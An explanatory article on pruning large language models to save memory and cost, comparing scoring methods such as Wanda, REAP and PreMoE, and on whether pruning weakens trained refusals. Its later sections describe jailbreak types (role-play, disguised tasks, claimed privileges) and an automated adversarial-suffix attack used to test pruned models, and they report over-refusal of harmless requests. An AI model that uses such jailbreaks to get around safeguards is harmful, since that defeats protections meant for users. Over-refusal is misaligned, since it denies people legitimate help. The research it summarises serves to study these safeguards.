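# Pruning language models to cut deployment costs, and what it does to their safeguards

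## What a language model is made of, and where its refusals come from

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller or faster. Companies prune large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, so that they fit cheaper hardware or do one job at lower cost. Developers also train the same networks to behave safely, above all to refuse harmful requests. Pruning that preserves a model's ability to write code may not preserve these refusals, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

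### Weights, tokens and layers

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule uses these scores to pick one token, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of running models on machines close to the user, describes this one-token-at-a-time design as the dominant one.

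Each layer, or transformer block, has two main working parts. Attention lets the vector for one token draw on the tokens before it, so that a pronoun can pick up what it refers to. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. In its plain form it consists of two grids of weights with a simple function between them:

output = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

Here x is the token's vector. The grid W₁ expands it into a longer list of intermediate values, f applies a nonlinear function to each value, and W₂ brings the list back to the vector's original length. Each intermediate value is a neuron, with its own row of W₁ and column of W₂. Many current models add a third grid that acts as a gate, so each neuron also has a row in that grid, but the basic structure is the same. Both parts of a layer add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so information can still travel up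 the stack if a layer is removed.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router, which is a small grid of weights, scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs. According to *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025), models use this design because extra experts add capacity without a proportional rise in computation, since only a few run for each token.

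Experts in a mixture-of-experts model may be less specialised than their name suggests. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training discourages specialisation. It penalises uneven use of the experts, which pushes the router to send some tokens to experts that suit them less well. The result, on their account, is a good deal of overlap between experts, which makes deleting some of them attractive.

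OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 36 layers with 128 experts in each, and its router picks four experts per layer for each token. Of its 116.8 billion weights, 114.7 billion are in the expert layers and fewer than one billion are in attention. Only 5.1 billion are used to process any given token. The model has 4,608 experts in total, each with roughly 25 million weights, and nearly all of them are unused for any given token.

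### Memory, computation and delay

Idle experts must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. Memory is therefore a separate cost, which grows with the total number of weights. Chen and colleagues note that a 70-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight needs about 140 GB for its weights alone. That is more than an 80 GB data-centre graphics processor (GPU) can hold. The largest mixture-of-experts models need even more memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that an operator must buy several GPUs for their memory alone, even to serve a single user.

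Computation per token follows the active weights instead. By that measure gpt-oss-120b is a model of about 5 billion weights, not 117 billion.

How long a user waits depends on both arithmetic speed and memory traffic, and their relative importance changes with the phase of the work. A model processes all the tokens in a prompt at once, and arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the hardware fetches weights from memory and uses them once, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as idle in the meantime. The wait for a long answer therefore depends largely on how many bytes have to move. Operators can reduce this problem by serving many users in one batch, so that each fetch is used for several people. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference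 Hardware* (2026) mentions this remedy.

Reducing one of these costs may leave the others unchanged. Deleting half the experts in gpt-oss-120b would remove about 57 billion weights and cut memory use by nearly half, but the amount of computation would hardly change because the router would still pick four experts per token from the 64 left in each layer.

### What pruning deletes

Unstructured pruning, the finest-grained kind, sets individual weights to zero where a scoring rule rates them least useful. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity, and 50% is a common setting. A stricter version imposes a fixed pattern. *ACE-Compression* (2026) defines the two-in-four pattern as one that removes two of every four consecutive weights. The sparsity is again 50%, but the zeros fall in predictable places, so some chips can skip them.

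Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads (the parallel units inside attention), or layers. This shrinks the grids of weights, so ordinary hardware benefits without special support, which is why Salim and colleagues describe structured methods as the usual preference for deployment. Expert pruning deletes whole experts. The router still has scores for the deleted experts, so the software must mask those scores and rescale the rest. Tokens that would have gone to a deleted expert now go to a remaining one, which may not handle them well.

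Developers also cut deployment costs with quantisation and distillation, and often combine methods. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits instead of deleting any. OpenAI quantised the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b to 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to 60.8 GiB and let the model run on a single 80 GB GPU. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

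*UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured how much several of these methods save on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | GPU memory | File size | Operations per pass | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.39 GB | 14.96 GB | 1.92 trillion | 955 ms |
| Half of all single weights set to zero | 20.39 GB | 14.96 GB | 1.92 trillion | 949 ms |
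| Two in every four weights set to zero | 20.39 GB | 14.96 GB | 1.92 trillion | 590 ms |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 10.53 GB | 5.40 GB | 1.92 trillion | 661 ms |
| Half the layers deleted, then distillation | 13.73 GB | 8.46 GB | 1.03 trillion | 548 ms |

Zeroing half the weights at scattered positions saved almost no memory or time. A zero takes as much space as any other number unless the storage format leaves it out, and the chip still multiplies by it. The two-in-four pattern cut the delay by more than a third because the hardware could skip the zeros, but memory use did not change. The operation counts are theoretical and ignore this skipping. Only the model in the last row improves on every measure, but Von Rad and colleagues estimate that training it takes 140 hours on a large cluster, compared with about four minutes for either kind of pruning in the rows above.

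### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge and abilities this way. OpenAI pretrained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. A model also learns dangerous information from its pretraining text unless developers remove it beforehand. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss data for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity.

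Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one using example conversations and rewards for good answers. In this phase, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to reason at length, use tools and refuse requests for things such as illicit advice. Because training has these two phases, a model's abilities are separable to some degree from its restraint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, mentions a "helpful-only" version from the training process that has no safeguards.

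A model refuses when it declines to answer a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful, such as "How do I blow up a house?" Declining a harmless request, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the source of both examples, shows how little training it takes to produce either behavior. Kim and Kim fine-tuned each of several base models on 1,024 general instructions with answers and 256 safety examples. In the standard version of the safety examples, the answer to a harmful request opens with a stock apology, then explains what is wrong with the request.

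After this training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in two common test sets. It also complied with only about 40% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and it declined to help with the balloon. When Kim and Kim deleted the apology from the training examples but kept the explanation, compliance with these harmless requests rose to 71% on one set and 60% on another. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose to 6% on the other. Kim and Kim think the stock apology had tied refusal to surface wording such as "blow up". The model with the standard training did worse on four tougher collections of harmful requests, some built to get around refusals, complying 21% of the time on average.

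A few hundred examples can install a behaviour on top of abilities that took trillions of tokens to acquire. Learning a behaviour late in training is little evidence of which weights carry it, so refusal may not be a thin, detachable layer. Refusal also doesn't come from post-training alone. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports tests on Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model without post-training. The model answered all eight times when asked how to kill a Python process (that is, to stop a running program). But adding a short cue could make it refuse a safe request, and other cues could suppress its refusal of an unsafe one. The base model can already refuse, and post-training makes refusals dependable.

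Over-refusal was a common problem in the chat models of 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Claude 2.1 refused a question about killing Python processes on a server, and adds that such behaviour has since become less prominent. The underlying tension remains, however. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how safety training that makes a model refuse more of the truly harmful prompts can also make it refuse more innocent ones.

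### Safeguards that stay behind

The two main kinds of safeguard around a commercial model are trained refusals and filters. A filter is a separate model that checks the user's message or the draft answer and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using both together. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computation to models that reason about safety.

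The outer layer can greatly affect what users get from a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, open to vetted users, have identical weights but different safeguards around them. Fable's safeguards block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Written instructions matter too. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat site, with its system prompt in place. Anthropic ran both tests with the production filters off.

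A model's weights don't include its filters or system prompt. A company that prunes a model on its own servers can keep its filters running, but someone who downloads and prunes an open-weight model starts with only the safeguards trained into the weights. OpenAI warns that some developers will need to add safeguards to match the protections on its hosted products. They can add a downloadable filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but its smaller version has about 20 billion weights, so anyone who pruned a model because they were short of memory may not have enough to run the filter too.

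### Why one rate is not enough

A model that declines everything refuses 100% of harmful requests and is useless. The refusal rate on harmful requests therefore means little without the refusal rate on harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put the two rates together with a method from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests it refuses. Then

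d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, c, measures its general reluctance to refuse, and a lower value means that it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompts of 13 models. The models differed greatly in d′, while changes of prompt mostly moved c. Every one of the 13 became readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, without reliably getting better at telling the requests apart. (The evidence is thinner for the three proprietary models, which answered about 30 test requests each against 850 for the others.)

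Kim and Kim trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B with the stock apology and another on explanations. The apology version refused 98% of harmful requests, against 96% for the other. It refused more often overall but was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with a d′ of roughly 1.8 against 2.1. If a pruned model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, it may be answering everything more readily, or it may have become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

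## Why and how unused parts are cut from deployed models

A general language model can write software, summarise court rulings and answer medical questions. A company that sells a coding assistant needs only the first of these abilities, but it also pays for the others because their weights take up memory on every machine that runs the model. This gets expensive with the largest models. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* that it needs about 750 GB of memory at one byte per weight, which requires two servers with eight data-centre GPUs each.

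Unlike a data centre, which can buy more memory, a phone has a fixed amount, so a model that doesn't fit won't run. Von Rad and colleagues describe compression for such devices as "a constraint rather than a choice". In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) consider removing experts particularly valuable for academic research and for people who run models on their own machines, where few requests arrive at once.

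This assumes that a single job leaves part of the model idle. Dong and colleagues tested that by running DeepSeek-R1 on problems in maths, science and coding. For each subject, they ranked the 256 experts in every layer by the total weight the router gave them. The top 16 experts were largely different for each subject. They then deleted the experts that ranked in the top 128 for only one subject. Without the maths-only experts, the model's score on a competition maths exam fell from 77.1% to 67.3%, while its coding score rose from 63.3% to 65.3%. Without the coding-only experts, its coding score fell to 55.7% and its maths score rose to 78.7%. The small gains are probably noise (the maths exam has only 30 problems), but each loss was in the subject whose experts had been deleted, as the theory of specialised experts predicts.

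### Halving Qwen3-Coder

Qwen3-Coder-480B is an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, offers two pruned versions of it for download, with 363 billion and 246 billion weights. The smaller one has half the original's experts.

| | Original | Half the experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in each layer | 160 | 80 |
| Total weights | 480 billion | 246 billion |
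| Memory for weights, at one byte each | 480 GB | 246 GB |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 8 | 8 |
| Weights used per token | 35 billion | 35 billion |

Total memory falls by 49%, slightly less than half, because attention and the other shared parts stay. The last row doesn't change because each token still passes through eight experts per layer. Hugging Face's *Qwen3 Coder REAP 363B A35B GGUF*, the download page for a version with 120 experts per layer, lists 62 layers. Deleting 80 experts from each layer removes 4,960 experts and 234 billion weights, so one expert has about 47 million weights. The 496 experts that a token passes through therefore have 23 billion weights. About 12 billion more sit outside the experts and run for every token. The total is 35 billion whether the router chooses its eight from 160 experts or from 80.

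The original weights are slightly too large for six 80 GB GPUs, while the pruned ones fit on four. An operator could also keep the same hardware and use the freed memory for customers' conversations, because the software stores intermediate attention results for every open conversation in the same memory as the weights. On a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in total, the original model leaves 160 GB for conversations and the pruned one leaves 394 GB, about two and a half times as much.

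### Scoring single weights

To delete half of a model, a developer needs a rule for choosing which half. The traditional rule for single weights is to remove the smallest ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why this works badly for large language models in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. A weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies, and in these models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 0.5 and receives inputs of 50 and 1, so it computes 0.1 × 50 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Deleting the smaller weight lowers the result by 5, while deleting the larger one lowers it by only 0.5.

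Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. To get ‖X_j‖₂, the software runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model. It then squares every value that input j takes, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, as calibration data.

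Wanda then works through the model from the first layer to the last. It ranks the incoming weights of each output separately by score and sets the lowest half to zero, so every output loses the same share of its inputs. The calibration text then passes through the pruned layer to produce the inputs for scoring the next one. For the two-in-four pattern, Wanda instead ranks each output's incoming weights in groups of four consecutive weights and sets the lowest two in each group to zero. It never adjusts the weights that remain.

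The square of a weight's Wanda score is the squared change in output i, summed over the calibration tokens, that would result from deleting only that weight. The rule is therefore exact for a single deletion but approximate for billions at once, where errors can add up or cancel. An earlier method, SparseGPT, adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for these errors, but it takes much more computation.

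The correction made only a small difference. Meta's LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven standard tests before pruning. With half its weights set to zero, it averaged 54.9% using SparseGPT, 54.2% using Wanda, and 46.9% when the smallest weights were removed. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 went from 67.1% to 67.0% with Wanda, and Sun and colleagues found that larger models generally lost less.

### Scoring layers

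Whole layers need a different score. *Block Influence*, from *ShortGPT* (2024), measures how much a layer changes the direction of the vectors that pass through it:

BI_i = 1 − average of (x_i · x_{i+1}) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_{i+1}‖)

Here x_i is a token's vector as it enters layer i, x_{i+1} is the same token's vector as it leaves, and the average runs over all calibration tokens. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. A layer with an average similarity of 0.98 has a Block Influence of 0.02. The method deletes the layers with the lowest scores. *ShortGPT* reports that removing layers with higher scores generally did more damage.

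The average can hide a layer that does a great deal for a few tokens and almost nothing for the others. Deleting layers can also badly damage a model's abilities. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, removed a quarter of Llama3-8B this way, and its score on school maths problems fell from 58.3% to zero. Retraining helps only up to a point. Von Rad and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, both cut to about half size and then distilled from the original. The version with fewer layers solved 30% of the same kind of problems, the version with narrower layers solved 52%, and the original solved 77%.

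### Scoring experts

The obvious way to score experts in a mixture-of-experts model is by how often they are used. A developer counts how many calibration tokens the router sends to each expert and deletes the experts with the lowest counts. This takes almost no computation, but it treats every use of an expert as equally important.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced DeepSeek-R1's routing on coding text in *PreMoE* and found that ranking experts by how often they are candidates for a token can be misleading. One expert ranked tenth out of 256 in its layer, with 61,977 tokens, but was the router's top choice for only 92 of them. Another ranked last, with only 8,382 tokens, but was the top choice for 59% of them.

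REAP, the method of Lasby and colleagues, measures what an expert contributes when the router does use it:

S_j = (1 / |X_j|) · Σ g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖₂

X_j is the set of calibration tokens that expert j handles, g_j(x) is the router's weight for the expert, and ‖f_j(x)‖₂ is the size of the expert's output vector. The score is the average of router weight times output size over the tokens in X_j.

In a hypothetical example, one expert handles 10,000 tokens, each with a router weight of 0.1 and an output of size 2, so its score is 0.2. Another handles 100 tokens, each with a router weight of 0.5 and an output of size 6, so its score is 3. REAP deletes the first expert and keeps the second. Pruning by frequency would do the opposite, as would a version of REAP that used the total contribution instead of the average, since the totals are 2,000 and 300. Cerebras' *REAP* (2025), the company's announcement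 of the method, describes the score as partly a measure of how often the router picks an expert, but the formula removes the effect of frequency by dividing by the number of tokens.

Lasby and colleagues derive the score from the error that a deletion causes. When expert j is gone, the router promotes some other expert i in its place, with a weight no larger than g_j(x). Leaving aside a smaller error from rescaling the other experts, the layer's output for that token changes by at most

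g_j(x) · (‖f_j(x)‖ + ‖f_i(x)‖)

The replacement varies from token to token, so its output size is hard to use in a ranking. REAP minimises g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖, the part that depends only on the deleted expert. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it assumes a worst case. The score doesn't measure how similar two experts are, so REAP will keep an expert with large outputs even if another could produce nearly the same ones.

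Merging, the main alternative, relies on that similarity: it averages the weights of similar experts instead of deleting any. Earlier studies had found that merging did better on multiple-choice tests, and Lasby and colleagues partly confirm this. When they halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, the best merged version scored 54.2% on multiple-choice questions, against 50.3% for REAP and 72.1% for the original. On writing code, the same merged version scored 36.4%, against 54.1% for REAP and 55.8% for the original. They attribute merging's weaker coding result to the router, which can no longer mix two merged experts in different proportions for different tokens.

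None of these scores has a separate term for refusals. A part of the model that matters for refusing is scored only on what it does with the calibration text, which for a coding model is usually about code. The download page for Cerebras' *Qwen3-Coder-REAP-25B-A3B*, a smaller pruned coding model, lists programming exercises, function calls and records of software agents at work as calibration data.

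### REAP at half size

Lasby and colleagues applied REAP to Qwen3-Coder-480B using a similar mix of calibration text, and did not train the model afterwards. These are the scores, in per cent, with half the experts removed.

| Test | Original | REAP | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, average of two test suites | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 |
| Fixing bugs in real software projects | 54.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
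| Calling outside tools | 69.0 | 67.4 | 19.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 69.2 | 50.6 |

The model pruned with REAP kept about 97% of the original's score on both kinds of coding and 92% on multiple-choice questions. Deleting the same number of experts, but choosing the least frequently used ones, destroyed the model's performance, so the difference came from which experts were deleted.

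The gap between coding and other tasks was wider for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. With half its experts removed, it scored 62.4% on writing code, down from 63.1%, and did slightly better than the original at fixing bugs. But its multiple-choice score fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and its score on tool use over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Lasby and colleagues ran each of these large models only once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but drops of 14 and 19 points are large enough to matter. They call the result "near-lossless", which is fair for coding but wrong for the model as a whole.

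REAP can also do badly when it removes fewer experts. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, used it to delete a quarter of the experts in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI models described earlier. The model's score slipped from 76.7% to 73.3% on a maths competition, but fell from 64.5% to 47.7% on graduate-level science questions. They attribute the damage to OpenAI's unusually strong version of the training penalty for uneven use, which left the router with almost equal preferences for the 32 experts in each layer and so gave little indication of which ones could be removed. On Mixtral, an older model with a much weaker penalty, REAP kept 98% of the average score.

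The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because REAP caused even larger losses in Google's Gemma-4-26B, whose routing is not unusually even by the researchers' own measure. Gemma's maths score fell from 75.6% to 35.6% and its science score from 71.2% to 53.5%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues propose a method, MESA, which totals the routing weight that each subject would lose and repeatedly raises the scores of the experts that serve the worst-hit subject. On gpt-oss-20b, MESA preserved the science score (65.5%) but reduced the maths score (63.3%) more than REAP did. It also stopped working well when they deleted half the experts.

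### Pruning for one domain

Dong and colleagues tailored the deletions to a particular job more closely than REAP did. Their method, EASY-EP, needs only 25 sample problems from the target field and the model's own answers to them. For coding, it identified over 90% of the 128 most important experts in each layer from five samples, and 99% from 25. The experts it picked using different sets of competition maths problems overlapped by more than 84%.

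The score for an expert is

I_j = Σ g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖₂ · (1 − cos(h, h′))

where h is the token's vector before the experts have acted and h′ is the vector afterwards. The first two factors are the same as REAP's. The third is Block Influence for a single token, and it gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot. EASY-EP adds up the contributions instead of averaging them, so an expert that the job uses constantly gets a high score. That suits a model with one job, whereas REAP's average is meant to protect experts that the calibration text seldom needs.

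Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 separately for each field, keeping 128 of the 256 experts in each layer, and tested each version on its own subject. These versions averaged 66.6% on eight tests, against 67.2% for the full model and 31.6% for pruning by frequency. When they combined the experts' scores from all the fields to make one general model of the same size, the average was 61.5%. This model held up well in maths and medicine, but the score on a test of financial knowledge fell from 82.1% to 58.0%.

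Keeping only 64 experts lowered scores much more in some fields than in others. The maths version scored 72.8% on the competition exam, compared with 77.1% for the full model. The medical version fell from 92.7% to 26.6% on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

PreMoE, from Pei and colleagues, avoids measuring the experts' outputs at all and relies on the router. For each token it takes the experts with the highest raw router scores, eight of them in DeepSeek-R1, and converts those scores into shares that add up to one. It counts an expert only if its share reaches a threshold, which is the average share of the top-ranked expert in that layer. The expert's final score is the average of its counted router scores over all calibration tokens, with a zero wherever it didn't qualify. (An adjustment makes negative router scores positive, since otherwise an expert the router had chosen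 could rank below one it had ignored.)

Pei and colleagues tested this on three models with between 30 billion and 718 billion weights. They pruned each model separately for maths, science and code, then averaged the results on six tests. With half their experts deleted, DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 75.5% to 76.5% and Qwen3-30B's fell from 80.7% to 79.9%. The average for the largest model, Huawei's openPangu-Ultra, fell from 79.3% to 78.5% with only 31% of its experts deleted.

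These losses are small partly because Pei and colleagues first looked for the largest cut that kept each model within one point of the original, then reported the results at that setting. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek-R1 with half the experts deleted, PreMoE retained 91.2% of the original's scores on three tests and REAP retained 92.0%. PreMoE's advantage there is that its measurements added 12% to the work of running the calibration text, while REAP's added 75%.

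The more important results are for tasks outside the field the model was pruned for. The figures below are DeepSeek-R1's percentage scores after half its experts were deleted to specialise it in maths or code.

| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | Coding | Graduate-level science | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.6 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| Pruned for maths | 97.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
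| Pruned for code | 87.8 | 66.4 | 40.9 | 56.7 |

A version pruned for science did worst of all on coding, at 8.5%. Dong and colleagues saw hardly any effect on other subjects when they deleted the experts for one subject, but they removed only experts that a single subject used heavily. Pei and colleagues deleted everything outside one subject's top half, including experts that several other subjects depended on. A company that uses Pei and colleagues' method to prune for code saves much more memory but gets a model that is noticeably worse at most other things.

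Developers can partly control how much worse a pruned model gets. Pei and colleagues ranked the experts by their usefulness across maths, science and code together, and added ordinary chat to the calibration text. The resulting half-size model scored 76.0% on the six tests and 71.4% on broad knowledge. Wider calibration text raised the broad knowledge score to 77.6%.

### Pruning by language, domain and task

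A model without separate experts can also be cut to fit a job, by removing neurons. One way to narrow it is by language. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, describes a model compressed for Polish with structured pruning and distillation.

Zhao and colleagues define a job by three things at once: its language, its domain and its task. One of their examples is summarising legal texts in Korean. Their method, Cus-Prun, uses a set of documents for each of the three. The Korean set covers many domains and tasks, the legal set covers many languages and tasks, and the summarising set covers many languages and domains. For every neuron, the method measures how much the layer's output would change without it:

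‖h(c without the neuron) − h(c)‖₂

where h(c) is the layer's output on document c. A neuron with one of the smallest effects on every document in a set is irrelevant to that set. Cus-Prun deletes only the neurons that are irrelevant to all three.

Because of this last condition, much of the knowledge that survives pruning is knowledge the job doesn't need. A neuron that matters for German contracts, for example, has no use in the Korean job, but it stays because it is active on the legal documents. This extra knowledge helps explain why the pruned models keep a fair amount of general ability.

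Zhao and colleagues removed 25% of Llama3-8B for each of three jobs, using 50 documents per set. The pruned models kept 92% of the original's performance on Korean summaries, 83% on English medical multiple-choice questions and 94% on judging the sentiment of Chinese shopping reviews. On three general tests, models pruned this way averaged 51.4%, down from 64.1%, with most of the loss in maths. Deleting layers by Block Influence instead reduced the average to 22.3%.

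### What pruning saves in practice

The percentage of weights deleted is a poor guide to savings. Zeroing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at scattered positions saves almost no memory or time, as the table in the previous section showed. Von Rad and colleagues also measured throughput, the number of tokens a GPU processes per second across all requests. It was 41,498 for the original model and 42,337 after pruning with Wanda. The two-in-four pattern, which Nvidia's chips can exploit, raised it to 71,194, a gain of about 70%.

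That gain came with a severe loss of quality. After Wanda pruning with the two-in-four pattern, the model solved 4.4% of school maths problems, down from 76.8%. It scored 27.6% on a broad knowledge test with four options per question, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Scattered zeros did less harm but still cut the maths score to 19.5%. These results are far worse than those Sun and colleagues reported for larger and older models on easier tests. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, lost less, with its maths score falling from 87% to 39% under the two-in-four pattern.

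Quantisation to 4 bits roughly halved memory use and was a much better trade-off. With AWQ, a common method, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 73.3% in maths, although throughput fell slightly. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that quantisation offers the best trade-off overall, which seems right for a small model without experts.

Developers still prune models mainly because they can combine pruning with quantisation. The Qwen3-Coder weights in the memory example already take only one byte each, and the trillion-weight Kimi-K2 was quantised to 4 bits before Lasby and colleagues deleted any experts. Deleting experts then halves the memory that the quantised model needs.

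Expert pruning mostly saves memory, and an individual user may not notice any difference in speed. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues cut gpt-oss-20b from 32 experts per layer to 24, its memory needs fell by roughly a quarter, but they don't claim that the pruned model answers a single request faster.

Reports of higher throughput are compatible with this, because throughput is totaled across all users. Dong and colleagues report that removing half of DeepSeek-R1's experts gave 2.99 times the throughput for the same amount of memory. They ran the full model across two eight-GPU servers and the pruned one on a single server, then doubled the pruned model's figure to compare them on equal hardware. Without the doubling, one server running the pruned model handled about 1.5 times as many tokens per second as two servers running the full one. Pei and colleagues, using Huawei's processors, report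 a smaller gain for the same model and cut, with 23% more throughput on half as many processors.

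## The view that moderate pruning leaves refusals intact

Refusals might survive pruning even though no pruning score measures them. At low sparsity, the deleted parts may matter little for any behaviour, including refusal. Some researchers have found that a lightly pruned model refuses more harmful requests than the original.

### Pruning LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, applied Wanda to three chat models with seven billion weights each: Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They pruned only the attention layers, at sparsities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and did not train the models further.

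Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories, and placed each task inside ten jailbreaks, making 2,250 prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some of these gave the model a role to play, some disguised the request as a different kind of task, and some claimed special privileges for the user. To grade the answers, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 150 answers they had labelled by hand. The fine-tuned model agreed with their labels on all 59 answers they had held back.

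The table shows the percentage of prompts that LLaMA-2 Chat refused, averaged over the ten jailbreaks.

| Type of task | Original | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity | 30% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 69.6 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 63.3 |
| Misinformation | 38.0 | 40.9 | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| Security threats and cybercrime | 72.0 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 62.2 |
| Drugs and dangerous practices | 74.9 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 70.2 |
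| Unlawful behaviour | 58.0 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| All tasks | 62.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 57.7 |

Refusals rose in every category up to 20% sparsity, then fell below the original rate in all of them at 30%. The average gain was modest, at 8.5% according to Hasan and colleagues, or 6.4 percentage points when calculated from the results for each category.

The averages combine very different results for different jailbreaks. At 20% sparsity, refusals rose against nine of the ten jailbreaks, by between less than one point and 22 points. At 30%, refusals fell by 19 to 31 points against three jailbreaks, rose by 12 and 14 points against two others, and hardly changed against the rest. Heavier pruning made the model less predictable as well as less safe on average, so a developer who tested only one or two jailbreaks could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

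The clearest support for the claim that refusals survive pruning comes from requests made without a jailbreak. The original LLaMA-2 Chat refused 86% of the 225 such requests, and the pruned versions refused 85%, 89% and 87%, in order of increasing sparsity.

Vicuna improved moderately after pruning and Mistral hardly at all. Both had refused far fewer of the harmful prompts to begin with. Meta had given LLaMA-2 Chat extra safety training based on human ratings of its answers, which the other two models lacked. Hasan and colleagues infer that pruning can intensify the effects of safety training that is already there. Three models that differ in many other ways are thin evidence for a general rule, but the idea makes sense: deleting weights is unlikely to teach a model to refuse things that its developer never trained it to refuse. (Work such as *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) has a different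 aim, which is to prune away harmful behaviour itself.)

### Results on a standard set of harmful requests

Hasan and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 Chat on AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, with the same jailbreaks. The original model refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts. At 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity it refused 5,704, 5,706 and 5,695. The gain of seven refusals at 20% is too small to count as an improvement, although Hasan and colleagues present it as one. Refusals stayed above 99.5% throughout, even at the sparsity that reduced them on the team's own, harder tasks.

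Their third test used an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. Because the search takes a lot of computation, they ran it on only ten requests. It succeeded on four with the original model, and on five, four, none and four at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. Hasan and colleagues call the result at 30% statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, and suggest that resisting a more efficient attack requires heavier pruning. But comparing four pruned models with the original makes one such result by chance more likely, and Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for samples this small, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The apparent protection also vanished at 40%, and ten requests are too few to show whether it was real.

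### Whether the pruned model was only weaker

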